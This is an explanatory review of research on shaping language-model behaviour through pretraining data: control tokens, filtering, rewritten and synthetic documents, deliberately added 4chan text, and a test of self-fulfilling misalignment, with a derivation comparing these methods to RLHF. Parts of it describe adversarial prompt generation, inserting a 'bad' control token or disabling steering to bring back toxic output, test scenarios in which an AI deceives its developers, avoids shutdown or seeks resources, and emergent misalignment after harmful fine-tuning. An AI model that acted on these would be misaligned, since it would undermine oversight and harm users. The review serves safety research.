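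The two weighted objectives reduced unwanted text only slightly, perhaps because their settings still gave it substantial weight. For toxicity, R ranges from −1 to 0 and RWR's β was 1, so a sentence that Detoxify was certain was toxic still had a weight of e⁻¹, or 37% of the weight of a harmless one. For personal information, β was 10, so even a sentence with one flagged item every ten characters had a weight of 0.99, making the objective almost the same as standard pre-training. Unlikelihood training worked well on toxicity but reduced unwanted text only slightly on the other two tasks. A weak penalty may explain the Python result, where α was only 0.01, but not the result on personal information, where α was 1, as it was for toxicity.

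On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, conditional training was slightly more accurate than standard pre-training. The researchers also fine-tuned the models on eight language-understanding tasks from the GLUE benchmark, with these average scores:

| Pre-training objective | Toxicity models | Personal-information models |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | 71.4 | 72.5 |
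| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| AWR | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| RWR | 58.2 | 70.1 |

The differences between standard and conditional training are about as large as the variation between repeated runs. RWR's toxicity model did much worse, scoring not far above the 53.4 that an untrained network reached after the same fine-tuning. The objective may not be the only cause, because for toxicity RWR and AWR used batches 16 times as large as the other methods did, so their models received far fewer updates from the same amount of text.

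The results were weaker on HumanEval, which tests whether a model can write working Python. The models trained with feedback generally solved fewer problems than the standard model, and only filtering matched it when each model had 100 attempts per problem. Filtering, AWR and RWR all matched or beat conditional training. One possible reason for the weaker results is that the labels concerned style, and tidy code can still be wrong. The test format may also have hurt conditional training, because the researchers blocked both control tokens after the first one, whereas nearly every line of the training code had a control token.

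On code, filtering had the highest KL divergence from a standard model but the best HumanEval score of the feedback methods, so KL divergence isn't a reliable guide to ability here. It also increases when a model writes differently from the standard one, which is what the feedback is meant to achieve.

### Adversarial prompts

A model that behaves well without a prompt may behave badly when someone provokes it. To test this, the researchers had InstructGPT write prompts to make each model fail. They started with a small pool of prompts and scored each one by how bad the model's 512 replies to it were on average. They showed InstructGPT four prompts from the pool, favouring the most effective, and asked for 20 more. They repeated this for ten rounds, and ran the whole procedure ten times for each model and task.

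On toxicity and personal information, conditional training's average score after ten rounds was up to ten times lower than standard pre-training's. Unlikelihood training was by far the most robust method on toxicity but the least robust on personal information. The prompts were still becoming more effective against every model when the test ended, so the researchers did not claim that any model was safe.

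The results for the most effective individual prompts are less favourable to conditional training. The worst toxicity prompt scored 0.96 against the standard model and 0.16 against conditional training, but the worst personal-information prompt scored 0.036 against the standard model and 0.058 against conditional training. That last prompt was a list of made-up email addresses, which the model presumably continued. The worst Python prompt scored 0.41 against the standard model and 0.71 against conditional training, although that score counts style errors in the prompt as well as in the reply. These are single examples, but they show that a lower average score doesn't guarantee a better worst case.

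The tests also assumed that the attacker couldn't change the control token. The model always started with "good" and could not produce "bad". When readers asked what happens with "bad", the researchers said the model tends to write toxic text. Anyone able to insert that token could ask for the behaviour the developers wanted to avoid. One reader suggested deleting the token before release, and the researchers replied that developers could also block the corresponding direction in the model's activations. The researchers did not report testing either defence.

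### Feedback throughout or only at the end

To compare early with late feedback, the researchers took standard models that had completed 50% or 90% of pre-training and used the feedback objectives for the rest. Every model saw the same total amount of text. The late runs therefore used feedback for 50% or 10% of training, well above the 0.1% to 1.6% that the researchers estimated was standard for fine-tuning at the time.

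Conditional training from the start produced less unwanted text than introducing feedback later. For personal information, its score was 0.0013, or about one flagged item every 770 characters. Starting halfway through training gave 0.0018, and using feedback only for the last 10% gave 0.0023, or about one every 435 characters. After ten rounds of adversarial prompts, the model with early feedback was as bad as a model with late feedback was after one round.

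The paper describes early feedback as "two to three times more effective" than the shortest late run on personal information, but its own scores give a ratio of about 1.8. It also attributes the score of 0.0023 to fine-tuning on 3.3 billion tokens, although it describes the experiment as using 300 million. Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), repeats the 3.3 billion figure. The 300 million figure fits the design, since 3.3 billion tokens was the whole training budget.

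A larger problem is that this comparison changes both the timing and the amount of feedback. A model with labels throughout is trained on ten times as much labelled text as one with labels for only the last 10%. Korbak and colleagues concluded that good behaviour is closely tied to the amount of feedback. This finding is useful to developers who can label a whole corpus cheaply, but the comparison is weaker evidence that bad behaviour is hard to unlearn.

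The late models also had to learn what the control tokens meant. The researchers report a notable drop in both behaviour and ability during the first 100 million tokens after introducing them, a third of the shorter late run. Some of the gap may therefore come from adding unfamiliar tokens late in training.

The experiment's most important omission is RLHF. The late runs used the same labelled text from other writers as the early runs, so the model got no feedback on its own mistakes. The researchers tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but left it out because its results were not competitive with supervised fine-tuning. The experiment therefore shows that labels work better throughout pre-training than at the end of it, but not that they work better than the on-policy feedback that made InstructGPT useful. A 124-million-parameter model may also be too small to test that fairly.

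Another concern is that the same scorer, Detoxify, was used for both training and grading. If Detoxify misses a polite but contemptuous remark, the remark gets the "good" label in training and a low toxicity score in the test. Conditional training is less likely than reinforcement learning to exploit such errors, because it imitates existing text instead of searching for whatever scores well. Still, the thirteenfold drop only covers toxicity that Detoxify can detect, and human readers might find a smaller one. The comparison between early and late feedback is less affected, since both sides used the same scorer.

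The researchers made more modest claims when discussing the work online. They didn't expect PHF to produce an assistant like ChatGPT as efficiently as RLHF does, but they thought it could reduce the amount of RLHF needed. Korbak likewise describes the two as successive layers that both condition a model on evidence about human preferences. The researchers also pointed out that once a developer has scored a corpus, any number of models can train on it, whereas RLHF requires scoring new answers in every run. They expected scoring to take little compute compared with pre-training because the scorer can be much smaller than the language model. The two were the same size in their toxicity experiment, but scoring would take a relatively small share of the compute for a large model.

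### Labels in larger models

When a reader asked whether the results would hold for models with billions of parameters, Korbak and colleagues said they weren't sure, but saw weak evidence for it because scores kept improving with more data. *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2023) provides more direct evidence. It tested a similar method on models of 357 million, 1.3 billion and 8.3 billion parameters. The largest runs used 150 million samples of about 2,000 tokens each, roughly 90 times as much text as Korbak and colleagues used.

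The researchers' labels were ordinary sentences, such as "This is a non-toxic post." Perspective API, a commercial scorer, rated each sample for toxicity. The researchers labelled 90% of the samples that scored at least 0.5 as toxic and 90% of those below 0.1 as non-toxic. The remaining samples, about 65% of the training set, had no label. They then measured how often a model wrote at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts at the same prompt.

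Across the 357-million and 1.3-billion-parameter models, putting the non-toxic label before the prompt reduced this rate by an average of 61% compared with standard pre-training. Replacing the toxic samples with non-toxic ones reduced it by 17%. For the 8.3-billion-parameter model, the reductions were 69.5% and 19.6%, so the advantage of labelling did not shrink in the larger model. Average accuracy on five language benchmarks stayed about the same. Most of the reduction in toxicity depended on including the label in the prompt, which suggests that the models had learned to distinguish toxic from non-toxic text more than to avoid toxic text.

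Prabhumoye and colleagues also tested the claim that filtering harms a model. Removing toxic documents without replacing them made the model 8% worse at detecting offensive or biased text, but replacing toxic samples with the same number of non-toxic ones made it slightly better. This counts against the idea that a model has to be trained on plenty of toxic text to recognise it, although Perspective's threshold left milder examples in the data.

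Prabhumoye and colleagues compared labelled pre-training with one method applied after pre-training, in which a model trains on a large amount of non-toxic text that it generated itself. In earlier work by another team, this method reduced a 357-million-parameter model's toxicity rate by 38% and lowered its benchmark accuracy by 1.4%. Labelled pre-training at the same size reduced the rate by 60% and raised accuracy by 0.9%. The two teams used the same pre-training corpus and a similar test, but they ran separate experiments, and Perspective's scores can change over time. As in the smaller study, the same scorer labelled the data and graded the results. Prabhumoye and colleagues defend this by citing a 0.97 correlation between Perspective's scores and human ratings.

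Part of the benefit of conditional training may come from prompting. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes models trained on text together with its source, and reuses the toxicity test from the 2023 experiment. Starting the prompt with Wikipedia's web address made these models' output less toxic, even though the address is not a label for human preferences. It also reduced toxicity, though by less, in a standard model trained without source labels. In the 2023 experiment, the conditionally trained model was prompted with the "good" token while the standard model had no prompt, so a standard model with a well-chosen prompt would have been a stronger baseline.

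Google used control tokens in PaLM 2, its 2023 language model. Korbak and colleagues describe this as follow-up work that got good results on toxicity while labelling only a fraction of the pre-training text. Google advertised the model's "built-in control over toxic generation". However, *Dolma* (2024), which reviews how developers document their training data, found too little detail about the control tokens or toxicity threshold for anyone to reproduce the method.

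## The case for rewriting or adding pre-training text

Labelling shows a model which parts of its training text people dislike. Some researchers think developers should go further and change the text itself. People write a standard for good text, an AI system applies it across the corpus, and the developer rewrites harmful documents or adds new ones that show the behaviour people want. Supporters argue that filtering out harmful text gives the model nothing to imitate when someone makes a harmful request. If a developer removes a racist joke, for instance, the model gets no example of a person responding to it well.

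### Safety Pretraining

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) combined scoring, rewriting, new documents and tags in one system. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on a public mix of educational web pages, code, mathematics and synthetic textbooks, and compared versions trained on different text.

GPT-4o-mini followed written instructions to score a sample of web pages for harm, from 0 (harmless) to 5, and gave a short reason for each score. The researchers trained a small classifier on 10,000 scored examples and gave the same instructions to a larger open model, Qwen 2.5-7B. Both then scored the corpus, and the researchers kept the higher score for each document. Using the higher score catches more harmful text but also flags more harmless text.

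Llama 3.1 8B then rewrote the documents that scored 1 to 3. The researchers had read examples at every level of harm and wrote the model's instructions to address the problems they kept finding. The model had to give context before any sensitive idea, explain why the material was sensitive, and make every sentence safe to read on its own. It wrote in 12 formats, from podcasts to classroom lectures, and produced more than 100 billion tokens.

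One of the original documents is a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The caption describes the three victims and mentions that such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the rewritten version, a child asks a parent about the picture, and the parent explains that lynchings were hurtful acts often connected to racism. Unlike the caption, the new text condemns the lynchings, but its opening leaves out the place, the date and the fact that such postcards were popular souvenirs. Rewriting can therefore lose facts it is supposed to preserve.

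Maini and colleagues did not rephrase documents that scored 4 or 5, which they considered too toxic. Instead, they had a language model turn each one into a conversation in which a user makes a harmful request and an assistant politely refuses, explains why and sometimes suggests an alternative. Llama 3.1 8B then turned these conversations into educational articles about the ethics of the requests. The researchers call these articles moral education.

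The last step adds a tag, a control token that means "potentially unsafe content". The researchers scattered it at random through text that had scored as unsafe, making up 5% of the sequence. They never put it in safe text, whereas conditional training marks the good segments too. The tag is also used differently once the model is trained. In a procedure called Safe Beam Search, the model keeps several candidate continuations. After each new token, the procedure checks how likely the tag is to come next in each candidate, discards the half where it is most likely, and keeps the most probable of the remaining candidates.

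### Results of Safety Pretraining

Before any post-training, the standard base model complied with 44% of harmful prompts and the safety-pretrained one with 11%. The researchers then gave all the models nearly the same supervised fine-tuning, which included examples of refusing harmful requests. This brought every model's rate down to a similar low level. The differences returned when they fine-tuned the models again on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems unrelated to safety. The table shows the share of harmful requests each model complied with after this second fine-tuning.

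| Pre-training text | Harmful requests complied with |
|---|---|
| Original corpus | 38.8% |
| Only documents that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rephrased documents | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |
| With harm tags as well | about 8% |

Filtering alone made the model less safe. Maini and colleagues think this happened because the model had never read unsafe text and so hadn't learned how to respond to it. Filtering did reduce toxicity in the experiments of Korbak and Prabhumoye and their colleagues, but those experiments counted insults in the model's own writing. A model that has read few insults may write few of them and still answer a question about making malware. Maini and colleagues' filter was also very strict, removing even documents with a slight risk, which scored 1.

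The full system's advantage is mostly that its safety training lasts better. The paper describes the rates before fine-tuning on mathematics as near zero, but it also says that the standard model's rate nearly quadrupled, which implies a starting rate of about 10%. Either way, a user who never fine-tuned the model would have noticed much less difference between the versions than the table suggests.

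The experiment also changes the amount of safety training along with its timing, because the safety-pretrained models read refusals and moral lessons during pre-training and then had the same safety fine-tuning as the standard model. Maini and colleagues did test the tags separately. A model that saw tags only in fine-tuning complied with about 30% of harmful requests, nearly four times the rate of a model that saw them from the start, but it had also seen far fewer tags. No version went through RLHF, so the results don't show that early text outperforms on-policy feedback.

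The safety-pretrained models did about as well as the standard one on nine benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. The evidence on needless refusals is less clear. The paper's introduction mentions a modest loss of helpfulness, but there was none in its test on 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects.

Rewriting also can't remove every dangerous ability, because a model can combine harmless facts into harmful answers. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports that models trained only on safe medical text could still answer harmful medical questions, and that simple attacks easily brought this ability out. The paper proposes inserting short judgements into the pre-training text at regular intervals, each assessing the safety of the passage before it. The aim is to teach the model the habit of checking for safety along with the content.

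### Adding toxic text on purpose

If a model needs to recognize harmful text, the simplest solution may be to include some in its pre-training data. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that adding toxic text to pre-training made toxicity easier to remove afterwards.

Their explanation concerns how a model stores concepts. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, and a concept such as toxicity often corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers. A model has more concepts than it has dimensions, so some directions have to overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a concept i as its overlap with whichever other concept is closest:

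entanglement of i = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

Each v is a direction of length 1. The result is 0 if the concept's direction is at right angles to every other concept's direction, and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. If the direction for toxicity overlapped with the one for slang, a developer who suppressed toxicity would suppress slang too. Li and colleagues proposed that a concept gets a more separate direction when the model reads more examples of it, so filtering out most toxic text should leave the direction for toxicity overlapping heavily with those for other concepts.

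They first tested this on a tiny model that had to fit 12 patterns into four dimensions, so some overlap was unavoidable and its average could not fall below 0.43. As the researchers added examples of the rare patterns, the entanglement of those patterns dropped sharply and approached that of the common patterns, about 0.8.

They then trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on the filtered web corpus C4 and varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a great deal of abuse. The amount of C4 text stayed the same, while 4chan posts made up between 0% and 25% of the total. They trained each version twice. With 25% 4chan text, a simple classifier could detect toxicity from the model's activations about one percentage point more accurately on average than with none. More parts of the model also represented toxicity very well, which matters because one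 of the correction methods works only on the best parts.

That method, called steering, needs no further training. It finds the 30 parts of the model that best distinguish toxic from harmless text and shifts their activations away from toxicity as the model writes. The researchers also tried a prompt asking for respectful text, supervised fine-tuning, and DPO on general preference data. Perspective API scored replies to prompts from Toxigen and Real Toxicity Prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. The table compares the model trained on C4 alone with the one trained on text that was 10% 4chan.

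| Correction | Toxigen, C4 only | Toxigen, 10% 4chan | Real Toxicity Prompts, C4 only | Real Toxicity Prompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

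The 4chan model was more toxic than the C4 model without correction, but less toxic with every kind of correction. DPO, the correction most relevant to human feedback, lowered the C4 model's toxicity only slightly but greatly reduced the 4chan model's. The two models then predicted ordinary text almost equally well.

Strong steering damaged the 4chan model's ability to predict ordinary text more than the C4 model's, so it looks better in the table than it is. It is fairer to compare medium steering on the 4chan model with strong steering on the C4 model, because the two did about the same damage. In that comparison, the 4chan model's toxicity was much lower on Toxigen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly higher on Real Toxicity Prompts (14.3 against 13.3).

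The benefit to steering peaked at about 10% toxic text and then shrank, and Li and colleagues expect the best proportion to differ for other models. Releasing such a model openly is also risky, because anyone who turned the steering off would have a more toxic model than one trained on C4 alone. Without steering, the C4 model and the 4chan model each gave harmful replies to about 80% of 200 adversarial prompts. With strong steering, the rates were 46% and 38.5% respectively, a difference of only 15 prompts.

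Li and colleagues agree with Maini and colleagues that removing harmful text can make a model harder to correct. The two teams disagree about what the model should be trained on instead, and neither tested the other's solution. Prabhumoye and colleagues had success replacing toxic samples, which also complicates the argument.

### Self-fulfilling misalignment

Text can also affect a model's behaviour by describing what AI systems are like. When a prompt describes a base model as an AI assistant, the model may draw on text about AI in its training data, including science fiction about machines that turn on people and research papers about how AI systems might deceive their developers. Self-fulfilling misalignment is the hypothesis that such text makes models more likely to behave in the ways it describes. Alexander Turner, a DeepMind researcher who wrote an influential 2025 essay on the subject,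 says in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* that the idea is still "pretty hypothetical".

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test of the hypothesis. They compared four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, each with 500 billion tokens of pre-training and 50 billion of midtraining. One version was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which language models had written to the researchers' specification. These documents showed AI systems behaving well in one version and badly in the other.

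To measure behaviour, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 read articles, podcast transcripts and a textbook on AI safety and write 4,174 questions about the risks these sources discuss. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it follow the developers' goals, or make it loyal to the AI's own values while appearing to follow the developers' goals. The bad option always offers something an AI with its own goals might want, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources.

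For each of the 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts, language models wrote synthetic documents about the same situation, with an average of about 2,800 in which an AI chose the good action and as many in which it chose the bad one. The documents took forms such as news reports, research papers and film plots, and explained why the AI had rejected the alternative. There were no documents for the 1,503 textbook questions, so these test whether the effect extends to other situations.

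The filter was deliberately broad. It removed any document that mentioned terms such as "OpenAI" or "large language model", or that combined a word like "robot" with a word like "dangerous". This cut 9.3% of the pre-training text, which the researchers replaced by repeating other documents.

The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model chose the bad action. In the post-training columns, the models were given an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

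| Pre-training text | Article questions, base model | Textbook questions, base model | Article questions, after post-training | Textbook questions, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7 | 39.6 | 33.5 | 31.3 |
| Filtered | 30.9 | 21.7 | 27.7 | 23.1 |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving badly | 50.8 | 40.1 | 20.9 | 14.5 |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving well | 9.2 | 5.9 | 9.3 | 7.1 |

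In the base models, adding good examples worked much better than removing discussion of AI. Adding examples cut bad choices from 45% to 9% on the article questions and from 40% to 6% on the textbook questions, while filtering cut them to 31% and 22%. Doing both cut the article figure to 4%, but after post-training the filter added little. A developer could therefore keep the existing corpus and add documents to it, which is much easier than finding every harmful description of AI. Tice and colleagues still think filtering is useful for keeping dangerous technical knowledge from a model.

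The evidence that bad examples make a model worse is weaker. Documents about misbehaving AI raised the rate by 6 points on the questions they came from and hardly at all on the textbook questions. The filtered model's lower rate supports the hypothesis, but the filter also removed a lot of ordinary writing about software and robotics. On personality tests, the filtered model's answers were closer to chance, which the researchers attributed to a poor understanding of how an AI system should behave.

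### The same models after post-training

All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations, followed by DPO on about 260,000 pairs of answers. The model trained on text about well-behaved AI still chose the bad action on only 9% of article questions, compared with 34% for the model with ordinary pre-training. Without the instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the figures were 13.2% and 34.9%.

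Post-training reversed the effect of the bad examples. The model that had read them throughout pre-training then made bad choices 21% of the time, less often than the ordinary model. This is the opposite of what one would expect from self-fulfilling misalignment. Tice and colleagues suggest that it may have the same cause as the 4chan result, with early exposure making bad behaviour easier to target in post-training. However, the documents did lasting harm when a model read them only near the end of training. That model still made bad choices about 42% of the time after post-training.

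The researchers also tested adding the good documents late. The next table shows bad choices on the article questions, along with the average score across seven benchmarks of general ability.

| When the model read the good documents | Base model | After post-training, no instruction | After post-training, with instruction | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% | 49 |
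| Throughout pre-training and midtraining | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% | 45 |
| Midtraining only | 6.0% | 24.2% | 13.8% | 47 |
| In an extra billion tokens after midtraining | 0.9% | 15.2% | 9.4% | 47 |

Training on the documents right at the end worked almost as well as training on them throughout, at 15.2% against 13.2%, with less than a tenth as many synthetic tokens. Developers could therefore test a new set of documents on an existing base model. Tice and colleagues put a full training run at about $35,000 and a billion synthetic tokens at about $500. But the result weakens the argument that good behaviour has to be present from the start. The midtraining result is harder to explain, because those documents came earlier than the ones in the extra stage but gave only about half of the full benefit when the model had no instruction.

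The documents lowered average benchmark scores by 2 to 4 points. Including them throughout pre-training lowered scores by 11 points on both ARC-Easy (school science) and PIQA (everyday physical reasoning). The model trained throughout on documents about badly behaved AI lost about as much on PIQA, so the descriptions of good behaviour probably didn't cause the drop. Some of the loss may be chance, since the researchers could afford to train each version only once and couldn't measure how much scores vary between runs.

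### How far the result reaches

Choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well over a long task, and models of this size couldn't manage tests that require using tools or reading long documents. The questions also have fairly obvious answers. GPT-5.2 chose the bad action less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to act like a misaligned AI.

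Models can apparently reach a low rate on the same questions without these documents. OLMo 2 7B, an open model of similar size, chose the bad action 7.7% of the time with the instruction, slightly less often than the best model trained on unfiltered text that included the good documents. OLMo 3 7B's rate was 13.3%. Both are more capable than the models in the experiment and had different post-training, so the comparison can't show what lowered their rates, but it does show that ordinary training can achieve a rate well below the 34% baseline.

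The baseline was weak partly because the early and late training had different targets. The synthetic documents dealt with deception and seeking power, which the questions test, while the safety examples in post-training mostly dealt with toxic language and people misusing the model. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that this mismatch complicates any comparison between the two. A fairer test would put the same situations into post-training, preferably with feedback on the model's own answers. Their post-training also had no reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily to teach reasoning.

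The held-out textbook questions reduce the worry that the model simply learned the answers from the documents, but the questions cover similar risks in the same format. Other results suggest that the effect is fairly narrow. Adding fiction during midtraining, including classic novels rewritten to give the hero a loyal AI companion, helped much less than adding documents about specific situations. Those documents hardly changed the model's answers on a standard personality test.

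Later research on synthetic documents has had mixed results. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reviews work in which the effects lasted through reinforcement learning, but finds that they can depend on the details of training. It adds that models sometimes misunderstand documents that contain negations, which is a concern when a document explains what an AI decided not to do. OpenAI has since also tested Tice and colleagues' documents.

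Further training on harmless material did not undo the benefit. After another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python, all of the models, including the one with ordinary pre-training, kept roughly the rates they had after post-training. In the Safety Pretraining experiment, by contrast, a standard model lost much of its safety after training on mathematics.

Harmful fine-tuning did undo the effect of the pre-training text. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned all four models, in separate runs, on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Every model developed emergent misalignment, meaning it became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples. No version of the pre-training text gave consistent protection. After fine-tuning on the financial advice, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI recommended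 absolute censorship when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

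## How labelled pre-training relates to reinforcement learning from human feedback

Conditional training labels text as good or bad before the model learns from it, while RLHF rewards the model's own answers afterwards. Under certain assumptions, both methods would ideally produce the same model. Most of the argument for this comes from *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022), which showed that RLHF updates the base model's probabilities on the evidence that its text is good. Conditional training is meant to reach the result of the same update, but it learns from different data, so the models differ in practice.

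### The optimum of the RLHF objective

RLHF trains a model π to maximise

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is here the base model and β sets the weight of the KL penalty. Without the penalty, the best π would write only the highest-scoring answer to each prompt. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and point out that it would happen even if the reward captured people's preferences perfectly.

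With the penalty, the optimum has an exact formula. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof, which starts from the answer:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β · [log π*(y | x) − log π₀(y | x) + log Z(x)]

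When this replaces r in the objective, the π₀ terms cancel. For each prompt, that leaves

J(π) = β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

Training can't change the first term, because it doesn't depend on π. The second term is optimal when the divergence is zero, which happens only when π equals π*. Ideal RLHF therefore multiplies the base model's probability for each answer by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

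### What conditional training aims at

With unlimited data and a network that could represent any distribution, a conditionally trained model would learn p(y | x, good), the probability of an answer given the prompt and a good label. By Bayes' rule,

p(y | x, good) = p(y | x) · p(good | x, y) / p(good | x)

This is also an original probability multiplied by a factor that favours good text, then rescaled. It equals the RLHF optimum if the base model has learned the corpus's p(y | x) exactly, the reward is log p(good | x, y), and β is 1. In that case exp(r/β) is p(good | x, y), and Z(x) is p(good | x). Korbak and colleagues use a similar reward in an appendix, the log-probability that a text is inoffensive. They are discussing fine-tuning there, not labelled pre-training.

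### A worked example

Suppose someone asks why a program crashes, and a base model has three possible replies. The first two columns of figures below are invented, and the rest are calculated from the formulas.

| Reply | Base probability | Chance of a good rating | Conditional training, or RLHF with β = 1 | RLHF with β = 0.5 | RLHF with β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clear explanation | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.781 | 0.866 | 0.719 |
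| A vague hint | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.217 | 0.134 | 0.268 |
| An insult | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.00002 | 0.013 |

For conditional training, multiplying the first two columns gives 0.54, 0.15 and 0.001, which sum to 0.691. Dividing each by 0.691 gives the third column. For RLHF, the rewards are log 0.9, log 0.5 and log 0.01. With β = 1, exponentiating them gives 0.9, 0.5 and 0.01 again, so the arithmetic is the same.

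Halving β squares the chance of a good rating before the multiplication. This has the same effect as keeping a reply only if two independent raters both approve it. The basic form of conditional training has no such setting, so a developer who wanted stricter behaviour would have to redefine "good" and label the text again. Neither method guarantees a good rating. The base model's replies would be rated good 69% of the time, rising to 81% at β = 1 and 85% at β = 0.5. A model could reach at most 90%, by always giving the clear explanation.

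The 2023 experiments used a threshold, so the same sentence always got the same label. The chance of a good label is then either 1 or 0, and the target is the base distribution with the bad text removed and the rest scaled up. Changing β doesn't affect the target, because 1 and 0 stay the same when raised to any positive power. Filtering the corpus with the same threshold has the same target. But a model trained on the filtered corpus has less text to learn from, so the two methods can still produce different models.

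Reward models in RLHF usually learn from comparisons, so their scores aren't log-probabilities of a good rating. If one answer scores 2 points higher than another, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of about 7 when the penalty weight β is 1, and by e²⁰, or nearly 500 million, when β is 0.1. RLHF with a weak penalty can therefore move a model much further than ideal conditional training would.

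### Why the methods give different models

In practice, RLHF may stop well short of its optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) says that RLHF approaches the Bayesian result as it converges, and reports that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a set distance. Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge that their theory doesn't explain why the average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during RLHF.

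Conditional training also depends on how much relevant data the corpus contains. If it has few polite replies to abusive messages, the model has to generalize what "good" means there from how the label is used elsewhere. In RLHF, a developer can generate and score as many replies to abusive messages as the budget allows. But RLHF can only correct what the model writes. If one reply in 10 is insulting, a batch of 16 will include an insult about 81% of the time. At a rate of one in 10,000, the batch will contain none 99.8% of the time, while a labelled corpus may contain millions of insults.

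No real model can represent every distribution, so both methods can only approximate the target, and they measure the error in opposite directions. Next-token training, including conditional training, minimises KL(target ‖ π), an average over the text in the target. RLHF minimises KL(π ‖ target), an average over the text the model writes. In the worked example with β = 1, a model that never gave the vague hint would have an infinite error by the first measure and 0.24 by the second. A model that gave the insult 5% of the time, with the other two replies in the right proportion, would have an error of 0.04 by the first and 0.13 by the second. Conditional training therefore penalises a model more for missing some of the variety in good text, while RLHF penalises it more for writing bad text. A conditionally trained model also has to use some of its capacity to predict the bad text.

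The formulas describe the result training should reach but not how it gets there. Two networks can give the same answers to every prompt a developer tests and still behave differently on other prompts or after more training, as happened in the Safety Pretraining experiment.

The methods also differ in whose mistakes they correct. During labelled pre-training, the model always predicts the next token after text that someone else wrote, but in use it has to continue from its own earlier words, including any mistakes. A model may also have faults that are rare in the corpus, such as inventing court cases, so few "bad" labels will cover them. On-policy feedback, like InstructGPT's, catches such faults when they appear in the model's output.

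### On-policy feedback during pre-training

Developers don't have to wait until post-training to judge a model's own text. Tan, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Pretraining*, had a finished, post-trained model supervise the pre-training of a new one at Meta. The method cuts each passage of the corpus into a prefix and the 128 tokens that follow it, and then repeats these steps:

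1. The new model writes between 1 and 16 continuations of the prefix.
2. In some versions, the post-trained model also rewrites the original 128 tokens to make them safer or better.
3. A post-trained model acts as judge and scores the candidates, which can include the original text and the rewrite.
4. The new model learns from the scores. It either uses DPO, with the best candidate as the preferred answer and the worst as the rejected one, or trains on the best candidate by ordinary next-token prediction.

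The rewriting leaves the prefix unchanged, so the model still receives harmful text as input and learns to continue it safely. Safety Pretraining rephrased whole documents instead. Early in training, the new model writes badly, so the judge usually picks the original text or the rewrite. As the model improves, the judge picks the model's own continuations more often.

Human judgement enters through the judge's instructions, which is its least direct form. The judge is instructed to decide whether a text is safe or, for quality, which of two continuations is more coherent. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B as the judge for safety runs. For quality and factuality, they used GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, without further training.

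Most runs trained a fully pre-trained 1.4-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for another 2,000 steps. In the table, the win rate is how often GPT-OSS-120B preferred a model's continuations of ordinary text to the original model's. Higher is better in every column.

| Training | Win rate | General benchmarks | Factuality | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50.0 | 47.6 | 42.3 | 76.9 |
| More next-token training, cleaner text | 49.0 | 46.8 | 44.0 | 76.9 |
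| More next-token training, unsafe text | 54.5 | 47.9 | 40.8 | 75.5 |
| Feedback on quality | 86.3 | 50.8 | 43.6 | 84.9 |
| Feedback on quality and factuality | 84.0 | 50.5 | 57.6 | 85.1 |
| Feedback on quality and safety | 73.6 | 49.1 | 38.0 | 91.1 |

The feedback improved general benchmark scores by a few points instead of lowering them, so there was no alignment tax on this measure. But feedback on safety left the model less factual than at the start, and feedback on quality alone barely changed factuality.

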